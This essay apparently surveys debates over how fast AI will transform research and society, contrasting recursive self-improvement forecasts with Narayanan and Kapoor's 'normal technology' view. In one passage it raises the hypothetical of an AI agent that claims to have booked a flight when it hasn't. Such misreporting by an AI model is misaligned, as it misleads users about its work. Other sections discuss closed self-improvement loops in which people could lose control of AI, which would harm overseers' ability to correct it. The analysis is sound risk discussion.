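*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues in part that recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi also argues that a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, and that METR found no bottleneck in the way. The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data on automation and got a similar result, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

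These forecasts concern the share of research that AI will do, which can't rise above 100%. Growth after that point depends on the returns to research and the supply of chips. Still, automation strengthens the loop. In the model with *λ* = 1.2 and a fixed supply of chips, growth slows if thinking contributes half of research effort, but accelerates if it contributes more than about 83%. If better AI could learn more from each experiment, thinking would matter more and chips less. A loop that looks weak while AI only assists people could therefore pass this threshold later, without any sudden change in the technology.

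Anthropic replies to Lambert's doubts about judgement and new ideas. It argues that great conceptual advances in AI are years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this work, Anthropic says, and models may eventually acquire judgement too, as they learned to explain jokes.

Anthropic adds that its figures imply "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good judgement. This goes too far. If people still had to do 5% of the work at their old speed, the gain could be enormous, but research could never become more than 20 times as fast, however capable Claude became at the rest.

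METR's failure to find a bottleneck gives only limited support to the idea of a runaway. The finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR's researchers say they aren't confident in it because their understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding does make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely. But in the model, progress can keep speeding up for a while without a visible bottleneck and still settle at a new pace, because each idea is a little harder to find than the last.

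### How far this future is from Kurzweil's

AI progress without a runaway can be close to the speed Kurzweil expects. His curve of computing costs is exponential, and capability in the model also grows exponentially without a runaway, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. AI that settled at twice its old pace could pass the thresholds on Kurzweil's curve earlier than he expects. The linear progress that Lambert predicts would take much longer to reach them.

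A speed-up with a ceiling could still be too fast for people to follow. If research became 20 times as fast, two decades of AI progress would take a year, and people might be as unable to foresee the results as Vinge expected. Even without a mathematical singularity, then, this future is an alternative only if the ceiling is low or research speeds up slowly.

Lambert and Naam agree with Kurzweil that tools help to build better tools, but they disagree with him about how much the harder problems that follow offset each gain. Kurzweil's record of falling computing costs can't settle this, because chipmakers also kept increasing their research spending. The steady trend could mean either that ideas stayed easy to find or that rising budgets made up for ideas getting harder to find.

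People and machines stay distinct because the loop needs no link to the brain, but people do less and less of the work. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code and only review it, and then their reading speed could limit the company's progress. In one of the futures it describes, people still choose the direction of research and judge the results, while a firm of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. One employee already reports days when everything breaks and they don't know why, or what they have been doing. If people build on improvements they don't understand, the limit that kept Engelbart's loop to a human pace no longer applies.

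Shortages of chips and data, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, would slow the feedback loop even if nobody agreed to stop it. But companies can buy more chips, and a new training method could make improvements easy to find again. Governments that wanted a firmer limit would have to impose one, for example by banning fully automated AI research.

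## Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as normal technology

A better AI model doesn't change a hospital or a law firm until somebody there works out how to use it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast on this delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over several decades because companies, professions and laws change slowly. They expect this even if models keep improving quickly, so their forecast doesn't depend on the growing friction that Lambert expects inside the laboratory.

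Narayanan and Kapoor count even major technologies like electricity and the internet as "normal." They expect AI to be another general-purpose technology, one that many industries adopt and that changes how they work. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that determines its own future.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and recommend that people treat it as one. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Someone could doubt the prediction but still accept the recommendation, for example because treating AI as a tool makes it more likely to stay one. They consider their prediction the median outcome but give no probabilities. They decline to say what comes after the world they describe, arguing that at the start of the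 Industrial Revolution it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but it would have been futile to try to predict computers.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. In the first, invention, researchers develop new methods such as large language models. Innovation is the work of turning those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and the last stage is diffusion through the wider economy. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates the stages with programming:

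| Stage | Example | Way to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much it helps users | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
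| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

A good result at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. An AI system can pass the bar exam, but legal work is different from answering exam questions, so a firm still has to find out whether the system helps with real cases. The stages also affect each other. Narayanan thinks that developers have learned most of what they can from the internet, and that AI now has to learn by doing, which it can do only as fast as people let it work.

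### How factories took up electricity

The main example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that owners first tried to replace the steam engine with electric power without changing anything else, and this didn't work. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement. Electricity could deliver power wherever a worker needed it, so owners could lay out the whole factory around the assembly line. They then had to train and hire workers differently, and governments had to write new labour laws.

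The economist Paul David (1990) notes that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, although farsighted engineers already imagined how electricity would transform homes, shops and factories. Productivity growth slowed in both Britain and the United States between 1890 and 1913. David suggests that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

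Steam power was also slow to bring gains. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that these came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. If such industries produce 2% of a country's output and their productivity grows 7.2% a year, doubling in ten years, they initially add only about 0.14% a year to the country's total output.

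The same arithmetic applies to AI. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan's slides estimate that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both productivity figures assume that people get about a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI. If AI use rose to 30% of work hours with the same benefit, productivity would be 7.5% higher. Spread over twenty years, that gain would be less than 0.4% a year, which would be hard to notice among the economy's ordinary ups and downs, but over three years it would be 2.4% a year, which would be obvious.

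Factory electrification is a good guide to the kind of change AI requires, but a less reliable one to how long it will take. Factory owners had to buy motors and often rebuild, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. Redesigning the office's work might still take decades, but there is no reason to expect it to take the same 40 years as electrification.

### People with better tools

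Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are powerful because they have mastered tools, and that AI will be one of those tools. Engelbart made almost the same point when he counted language and training as parts of a person's intelligence. Most comparisons between AI and people assume instead that the brain fixes human ability. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a fair comparison is between AI and people who also have AI, and progress in AI can improve both.

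Narayanan distinguishes three limits on what people can do. In chess, the limit is computation, so a faster machine can far outperform people. In writing, the limit is the task itself. In medical research, the limit is a lack of knowledge, and a clever machine must wait for experiments just as people do. He and Kapoor think most important work is unlike chess, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

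Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time specifying what AI should do and controlling it. For example, someone might audit a system before a company uses it, or monitor it and step in when it behaves unexpectedly. This would redefine nearly all work, but Narayanan observes that the same thing happened in the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over most physical labour and people moved to other jobs.

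Narayanan also uses the case of radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Another possibility is that law and habit protect the job, in which case it would be safe only as long as they last.

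In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan compares a software engineer's work to a sandwich: roughly a third is deciding what to build, a third is writing the code, and a third is delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. If AI did the middle third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would finish 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan reports that engineers instead spend the time saved on the outer layers, and that the number of employed engineers is still rising, though perhaps a little more slowly.

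His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objects that companies founded around AI might organise themselves differently and replace much of this human judgement. The history of electricity partly supports him, since a new factory had no old layout to preserve. New companies don't need to persuade old ones to change if they can take the old ones' customers. But a start-up can't change the law on who is liable when software fails, and a bank may still want a person to hold responsible.

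### Alexander's objections and the replies

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded to most of his case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, but declined to reply point by point because they thought he had misidentified the main disagreements.

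Alexander first attacks the idea that AI will spread slowly. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for this idea came from high-stakes decisions. They had collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious, because one tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of real cases.

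Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most careful users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants a sepsis detector has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor needs nobody's permission to type a treatment plan into a chatbot. He cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

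Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he confuses deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model at once, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

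The two figures for doctors are so far apart that the surveys probably counted different things, and neither measures how much patients' treatment changed. Doubling in a year is slow only by comparison with those first two months. On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about ordinary employers, while Alexander has the better case about AI companies, which face little regulation and can use a new model immediately. He also expects governments and armed forces to adopt AI early, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

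His second objection is to the claimed speed limits on AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. Developers could let the cars try harder roads only as they became safer. Alexander, like Davidson, points out that teenagers learn to drive quickly, so the delay may mean only that current AI learns inefficiently. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design can't remove limits outside the machine.

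Both are partly right, because learning to drive is a different problem from proving that a driver is safe. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a new car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the test cars must drive about 300 million miles, which is a year of driving for 10,000 cars each covering 30,000 miles. A car that learned as quickly as a teenager would need the same test. But regulators could accept a simulation or a lower standard, so the limit depends partly on their choice.

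The essay also says that AI researchers herd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. It says automation of their work will probably increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander accepts that herding is possible, and he doesn't expect a sudden jump either. But he compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. The dispute is therefore about how fast gradual progress will be.

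Alexander's third objection is to Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of superintelligence. They call intelligence poorly defined and impossible to measure on a single scale. Alexander replies that the same is true of size, since a long thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, but it doesn't establish how much a more intelligent machine could achieve.

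Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think some error in these tasks is unavoidable and that people are already close to the minimum. Alexander sees no reason why the minimum should be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits forecast as well as anyone could, but researchers later identified "superforecasters" who beat them.

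Narayanan and Kapoor say they never claimed that human performance was fixed. They say better polls and training will improve forecasts, and that AI may help produce both. They claim only that vast amounts of computation don't improve forecasting as they do chess, so a well-trained team with fairly simple software can extract nearly all the available information. This makes their position more reasonable, but also harder to test. If the human team can use the latest AI, the test changes from whether people match machines to whether they add anything to them. In chess, people did so for only about a decade after machines took the lead.

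### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, working from a first draft by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI automates a task, the people who did it can usually switch to another, and when it automates part of AI research, some other part will slow the work.

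Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if someone developed and deployed it within a decade, because it would adapt to new tasks better than displaced workers could. They accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from the world outside the laboratory, which would slow its development. If it arrived more slowly, their framework might still help, although they regard that endpoint as too distant to plan for.

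This concession makes clear what would disprove the thesis, and the other side expects that to happen fairly soon. When they signed, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The two sides predict much the same for the next few years, so evidence from this period can't easily show which is right. They all thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. An average score can hide rare but spectacular failures, such as an agent that claims to have booked the flight when it hasn't.

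They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's mathematical papers of October 2026 cast some doubt on that prediction, though mathematics requires no laboratory and mathematicians still have to check the results. If the prediction fails, both camps will have been wrong, so the failure won't show which of them is right about the economy.

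### Adoption, revenue and software

Spending on AI suggests faster change than the figures for work hours do. Alexander argues that what users are willing to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them, and that this amount is growing at a historically rapid rate. The growth of Google's cloud sales in 2026 supports his argument.

But AI revenue can rise quickly even if AI diffuses slowly to new firms. If 20 firms in 100 spend $1,000 each on AI one year, and 22 firms spend $3,000 each the next, revenue more than triples, from $20,000 to $66,000. Adoption rises by only two percentage points, and the other 78 firms work as they did before. The rise in revenue does show that firms already using AI are finding more uses for it, or at least hope to, and their competitors may have to follow.

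Revenue also measures what customers pay, which can differ from what society gains. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that in competitive fields such as law, AI may only help each side do more against the other. If two opposing lawyers each use AI to write twice as many pages, both clients pay for the software and the judge has twice as much to read.

Software engineering is the best early test, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan says many companies have basically reached the point where AI can write nearly all their code. He says they release software moderately faster, but it remains unclear whether users are better off, and problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout are still emerging. A year earlier, many people had thought that at this point output would increase enormously, customers would write their own programs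 instead of buying them, and engineers would become obsolete.

Anthropic's figures show a similar gap, since its engineers' daily code output has grown far more than the pace at which its models improve. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that writing code is no longer the bottleneck. The sandwich model predicts this gap, but it would also appear if much of the extra code had little value. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to track what happens to the code after engineers write it.

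Narayanan's reading calls for some caution because he is defending his own thesis and relies on judgement rather than measurement. His note also covers only about a year. He argues that adaptation takes decades and has barely begun in software, so he would expect disappointing results now, but they can't show that the eventual gains will arrive slowly. Someone studying factories in 1900 would also have seen small gains and would have had to wait to learn how fast the larger ones came.

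### How to test the predictions on forecasting and persuasion

The forecasting prediction compares AI with trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, so an AI that beats ordinary volunteers or a single expert without software doesn't refute it. The prediction also covers only geopolitical events. A system might forecast sales or the weather very well and still be no better than a good team at predicting elections.

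Even a suitable contest needs many questions, because luck strongly affects the score on any single forecast. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and nobody can do better. One who says 60% will average 0.22, of which only 0.01 comes from the forecaster's error and the rest is unavoidable.

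If every question were like this one, it would take about 340 independent questions for a gap of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error. In a short contest, a perfect forecaster could easily tie with one who is ten percentage points off, so a tie is weak evidence that people have reached the limit. A steady lead for AI over hundreds of questions would be much stronger evidence that they haven't, though someone would still have to decide whether a lead of 0.01 is "meaningful". Ten percentage points might matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy.

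The persuasion prediction concerns only persuading people to act against their own interests. If an AI changes more opinions than a champion debater, it has shown great skill, but the listeners may have lost nothing by changing their minds. If it raises more for charity than professional fundraisers do, the donors have given up money, but many will be glad they did. Such results would be evidence against the broader idea that people are already close to the limit in persuasion, and would make the prediction less plausible without directly testing it.

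A direct test would be hard to run ethically, because researchers would have to try to harm their subjects. They could keep the stakes small, for example by giving participants some money and having an AI and a trained person try to talk them into giving it up. Criminal fraud may provide better evidence, although its success rates are rarely published. In both areas the prediction also concerns future models, so it would remain unsettled even if people clearly outperformed the models of 2026.

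### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more concerned about self-improvement since 2025. In *At a glance*, they summarise their May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, as the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In their September 2025 guide, they said their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the limits on AI's power lie largely outside the AI. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

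Narayanan moved this exception from the footnote into the main argument in his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He now called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still didn't think any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he said he wasn't very worried about the possibility.

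Narayanan ended the keynote with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence" and advised his audience to develop skills that complement AI, such as judgement and taste. Some people in Silicon Valley are instead trying to get rich before their skills lose their value. He argues that they will have wasted the best time in history to learn if AI turns out to amplify people's abilities. That is true, but if AI replaces people, those who spent these years learning will have lost something too, so the right choice depends on how likely each outcome is.

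Narayanan goes further in the September note, where he warns against reading an intelligence explosion into an Anthropic chart on the automation of the company's research. In his view, a company that delegates tasks to AI hasn't necessarily automated them, automating every task doesn't automate the whole process, and an automated process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He doesn't rely on his own team's finding that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, because developers might soon overcome those limits.

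He is more worried that AI will worsen herding, because researchers who all use similar models will come to have similar ideas. Each researcher could then produce more without the field advancing any faster.

Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people chances to notice and correct what AI is doing. They needn't check every task, as long as they check often enough over the whole process. A fully closed loop, in which AI develops its own successors without people, would remove those chances, and he says people could lose control at that point. He thinks regulators should focus on regulating such loops, which he considers more important and more tractable to regulate than the amount of computation a company uses. Anthropic likewise says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

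This changes the advice. The 2025 guide advised people to worry less about how fast AI develops and to concentrate on how they deploy it. A closed loop would run inside a company before any hospital or law firm had to adopt anything, so slow adoption outside couldn't restrain it. Narayanan can still argue that a powerful model in a laboratory won't transform the economy overnight, but the company could lose control of the model there even if it had no customers.

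### What would refute the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as almost tautological. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and much has to happen between a new capability and its effect on society. Few people would deny this, and it would be hard to refute with evidence. Their claim that those steps will take decades is much stronger, and it is the one that conflicts with Kurzweil's and Alexander's forecasts.

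Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a spectacular one should change anyone's opinion of their view. This is consistent, since they don't forecast that capabilities will stall, but it means that evidence against them has to come mostly from the later stages. They have also declined to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think people's choices could still lead to radically different futures. That is a fair reason not to predict details, but they could still say what rate of productivity growth or decline in employment would be too fast for a normal technology.

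Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI by 2035 would prove them wrong. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* seems to attribute a test with an earlier date to Narayanan. He would reportedly change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This report is second-hand, and people could argue for a long time about what counts as "fairly general".

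A better test is the prediction in Narayanan's September note that the pace of progress will not change suddenly, even as AI comes to lead nearly all the tasks in Anthropic's research. On Todd's extrapolation, the company could reach that point by the end of 2027. If progress then keeps accelerating with people doing little of the work, the idea of a lasting human bottleneck will be hard to defend. If progress stays at about its present pace, Narayanan will have been right about the case that Alexander considers most important.

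theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a post by a pseudonymous blogger, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. The blogger suggests a way to get there, which is to pay people to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings. This might work for a great many jobs. But even a machine that could do everything wouldn't replace everyone at once. Patients might refuse it, and a legislature might take years to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Total ability would undermine the belief that people will remain useful in the long run, while the claim about decades could survive for some time.

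### Slow institutions and fast machines

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kurzweil most about how long technology takes to get from the laboratory into daily life. They could accept his whole curve of computing costs and still point to air traffic control, which relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of slow adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that technology drives its own development. In their account, people try a product, developers learn from the results, and organisations gradually rearrange their work around it. Kurzweil's better tools still matter, but so do employers, voters and regulators, who can speed up or slow down change. This makes the details hard to predict. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a forecast in 2021 that proved remarkably accurate about AI technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society.

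People and machines remain distinct because people set the goals, check the work and are accountable for it. Co-superintelligence doesn't require linking machines to the brain. But a company that only needs someone to blame may just have a person sign off on the work, which would make the distinction matter little.

Safety rules, the time people need to learn, and the need for real-world evidence all make a runaway less likely, and they work without a treaty. They constrain AI most where it has to act in other people's institutions and least inside the companies that build it. Slow institutions also do harm, because a hospital that takes twenty years to trust a dangerous tool may take just as long to trust one that would have saved its patients.

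## People, institutions and computers changing one another

A hospital changes as it learns to use a new technology, and developers change the technology in response to how the hospital uses it. Several writers centre their accounts of the future on this mutual change, or coevolution. While Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask how long institutions will take to absorb AI, writers on coevolution ask what the institutions, the people in them and the machines will each have become by then.

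### Lee and the boats of Brittany

Edward Ashford Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *The Coevolution* (2020) that people have much less control over technology than they think. In an essay about the book for the website Rorotoko, he borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain. Fishermen in Brittany copy their boats from older boats, and nobody copies a boat that sinks on its first voyage, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee thinks software develops in much the same way. He calls the opposite belief, that engineers deliberately decide every feature, "digital creationism".

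Lee held that belief himself for most of his forty years as a programmer. In FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he explains that programmers rarely start from scratch. They take code from libraries and public websites and write a little of their own to connect the pieces, much as a virus carries DNA from one bacterium to another. Most programs soon fall out of use. The few that spread become material for other programmers, and some become programming tools, which guide how their users think.

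Selection of this kind favours software that spreads, whether or not it helps people. Suppose two apps start with the same number of users. One stays the same size, while the other is slightly more habit-forming and grows 5% a month. After five years the second has about 19 times as many users (1.05^60), even if nobody set out to make it habit-forming. Lee explains Facebook's success this way, as the survival of one program among thousands that did similar things. He therefore expects little from laws that only constrain engineers and companies. Privacy laws, for example, have produced long notices that people accept without reading. He would rather intervene at several points in the process, including by teaching children how technology affects them, and thinks that "nudging is probably the best we can hope for".

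This account fits apps better than it fits the largest AI models. The sea can select among boats because there are many of them, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. One company's decision about what to train its model for can therefore matter a great deal. Some selection still happens, because these companies copy one another and customers choose among their products, but the designers have more influence than Lee's comparison suggests.

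Lee compares people's present relationship with computers to their relationship with their gut bacteria. A person is far more complex than the bacteria but falls ill without them, and he thinks that switching off every computer today would cause mass starvation. He expects the dependence to deepen until perhaps neither side can live without the other. He thinks machines are unlikely to discard people, because a parasite that destroys the host it needs tends to die out too. People also fight harmful software, as they did in 2017 by protecting computers against the ransomware WannaCry. *Edward Ashford Lee. The Coevolution* (2021), a review in *Philosophy in Review*, reports that Lee considers symbiosis the most likely outcome, rather than people's integration with machines, which is roughly what Kurzweil expects, or their annihilation.

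The argument from parasites holds only while machines need people. Lee said in 2020 that machines would not progress very rapidly if people stopped working on them. That is probably still true, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If machines could one day maintain and improve themselves, selection would no longer favour the ones that keep people alive and well.

Lee also attacks the view of the mind that makes uploading it to a computer seem possible, though he doesn't name Kurzweil. Digital computers process discrete data in discrete steps. Lee says nobody has shown that brains do the same, since the exact timing of signals between neurons matters and thinking may partly consist of a body's interaction with its surroundings. He also cites a result by the mathematician Claude Shannon implying that an imperfect communication channel can carry only a finite number of bits. Uploading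 a mind therefore assumes that a finite number of bits can represent it, which Lee thinks no experiment could test.

One possible answer is that brains are noisy too, so a copy might not need more detail than the brain itself can use. Kurzweil's merger also adds artificial neurons to a living brain, which doesn't require a complete copy. Lee's remarks about DNA are a bigger problem for Kurzweil, who estimated the length of the brain's design from the size of the genome, a kind of inference Lee calls the "DNA fallacy". Biologists who want to recreate a woolly mammoth plan to put its DNA into an elephant's cell and then put the cell into an elephant's womb, and the cell and womb both supply information that the DNA lacks. Lee doesn't estimate how much, so his objection doesn't show whether Kurzweil's figure is slightly or far too low.

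### A loop through a social media feed

In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) study the feedback loop between users and recommenders, the AI systems that suggest posts, products or driving routes. Users' choices supply the data that train a recommender, which then influences their next choices.

A user opens a social media app and sees posts that a recommender has picked for her. She reads some, ignores others and follows a new account. The company records what she did and later retrains the recommender on her choices and those of millions of other users. The retrained system shows her more posts like those she read, along with posts from the account she followed. Her choices from this new selection become data for another round of training. Librarians and friends have long recommended things, but a recommender reaches far more people, keeps a record of how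 they respond, and can learn from it with little human oversight.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, measured one half of this loop, the recommender's effect on users. In the summer of 2023, they ran an experiment with 4,965 active users of X, formerly Twitter, in the United States. Some users switched from the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, to the feed that X's algorithm arranges. Others switched the other way.

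After seven weeks, people who had moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and inflation. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was gone.

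The effects were small. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, puts them at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations in PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd to 55th. The experiment found no change in which party people identified with, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests party loyalties may take much longer to shift. But most users have seen algorithmic feeds for years rather than weeks. This may also explain why earlier experiments, including a collaboration with Facebook's owner Meta, found little effect. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those experiments switched the algorithm off and could not show whether it had already changed people's views.

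None of these experiments measured the other half of the loop, in which users' altered choices retrain the recommender. That half could matter more than the first. Suppose each round of retraining causes a further shift in opinion half as large as the one before. The total is then twice the first shift. If each shift is 90% as large as the one before, the total is ten times the first. Pedreschi and colleagues say researchers can't work out this ratio because platforms rarely release the data. Researchers would need to know what the recommender suggested in each round, how users reacted and how the company retrained the system.

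Simulations give some idea of what a complete loop can do. Ensign and colleagues, whose work Pedreschi and colleagues describe, simulated a program that sends police each day to the district where it predicts the most crime. In a simplified version, two districts are equally dangerous, but the records happen to show 11 crimes in the north and 10 in the south. The program sends every patrol north, where officers discover five crimes a week. After ten weeks the records show 61 crimes in the north and still 10 in the south, because no police have patrolled there. In the full simulation, the predicted pattern of crime also became unrealistic compared with the historical data.

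Ensign and colleagues corrected the program by making it less likely to send police back to a district as the crimes they discovered there entered the data. A designer's small decision can evidently change the result of a loop a great deal, which is some evidence against Lee's claim that users and culture matter more than engineers. In another simulation, by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender with perfect knowledge of users' tastes narrowed their interests fastest. A larger pool of items slowed the narrowing, as did some randomness in what users chose.

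A recommender can also help each user while harming the group. Suppose ten readers each buy a different book, and an online shop then persuades all ten to buy the same bestseller as well. Each reader now has two books, but a single title makes up half of all sales. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers from crowded motorways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. Each driver was trying to save time, but together they filled the streets, and residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

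### Models as markets and libraries

A town or a government agency can also change a computer system and be changed by it in turn. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that people misjudge this process because they compare AI models with individual minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) instead compare the models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use knowledge held by others they will never meet.

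Institutions have long processed more information than any individual can, and nobody calls this superintelligence. The price of wheat summarises harvests, shipping costs and demand all over the world, and a baker can act on it without investigating any of them. A census reduces millions of lives to a few categories that officials can count. A large language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers during training. No person could read all this material, just as no person could work out the price of wheat from first principles.

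In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi concentrate on what these summaries leave out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central bankers watched a few variables, such as inflation, and paid little attention to the growing trouble in the housing market. An omission can also make one group richer at another's expense. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade required a quality score of 60 and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sold for 80 cents. A merchant could buy 100 bushels that scored 70 and 100 that scored 50 for $180, mix them to get 200 bushels that scored 60, and sell those for $200. Farmers felt cheated by such mixing but found it hard to explain what was wrong with a system that looked purely technical.

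Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels over AI, in which people may find it even harder to say how a model has harmed them. They also expect AI models to do worst with unusual cases, because developers train them to perform well on average. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 public comments on a proposed rule, and ten of them describe a problem nobody had thought of. A model could sort 99.9% of the comments correctly and still miss all ten, which may be the only ones that could have improved the rule.

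In their main example, bureaucracy, Farrell and Shalizi respond to some enthusiasts' hope that AI agents will replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. They argue that much of an official's work is choosing between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the American agency that ran public works had to balance reviving the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. No calculation could find the best balance until somebody had decided how much each aim mattered. This is a strong argument that AI couldn't make such choices objectively, but a weaker one that people will keep making them, because officials could let a model imitate their past compromises and the public might not notice.

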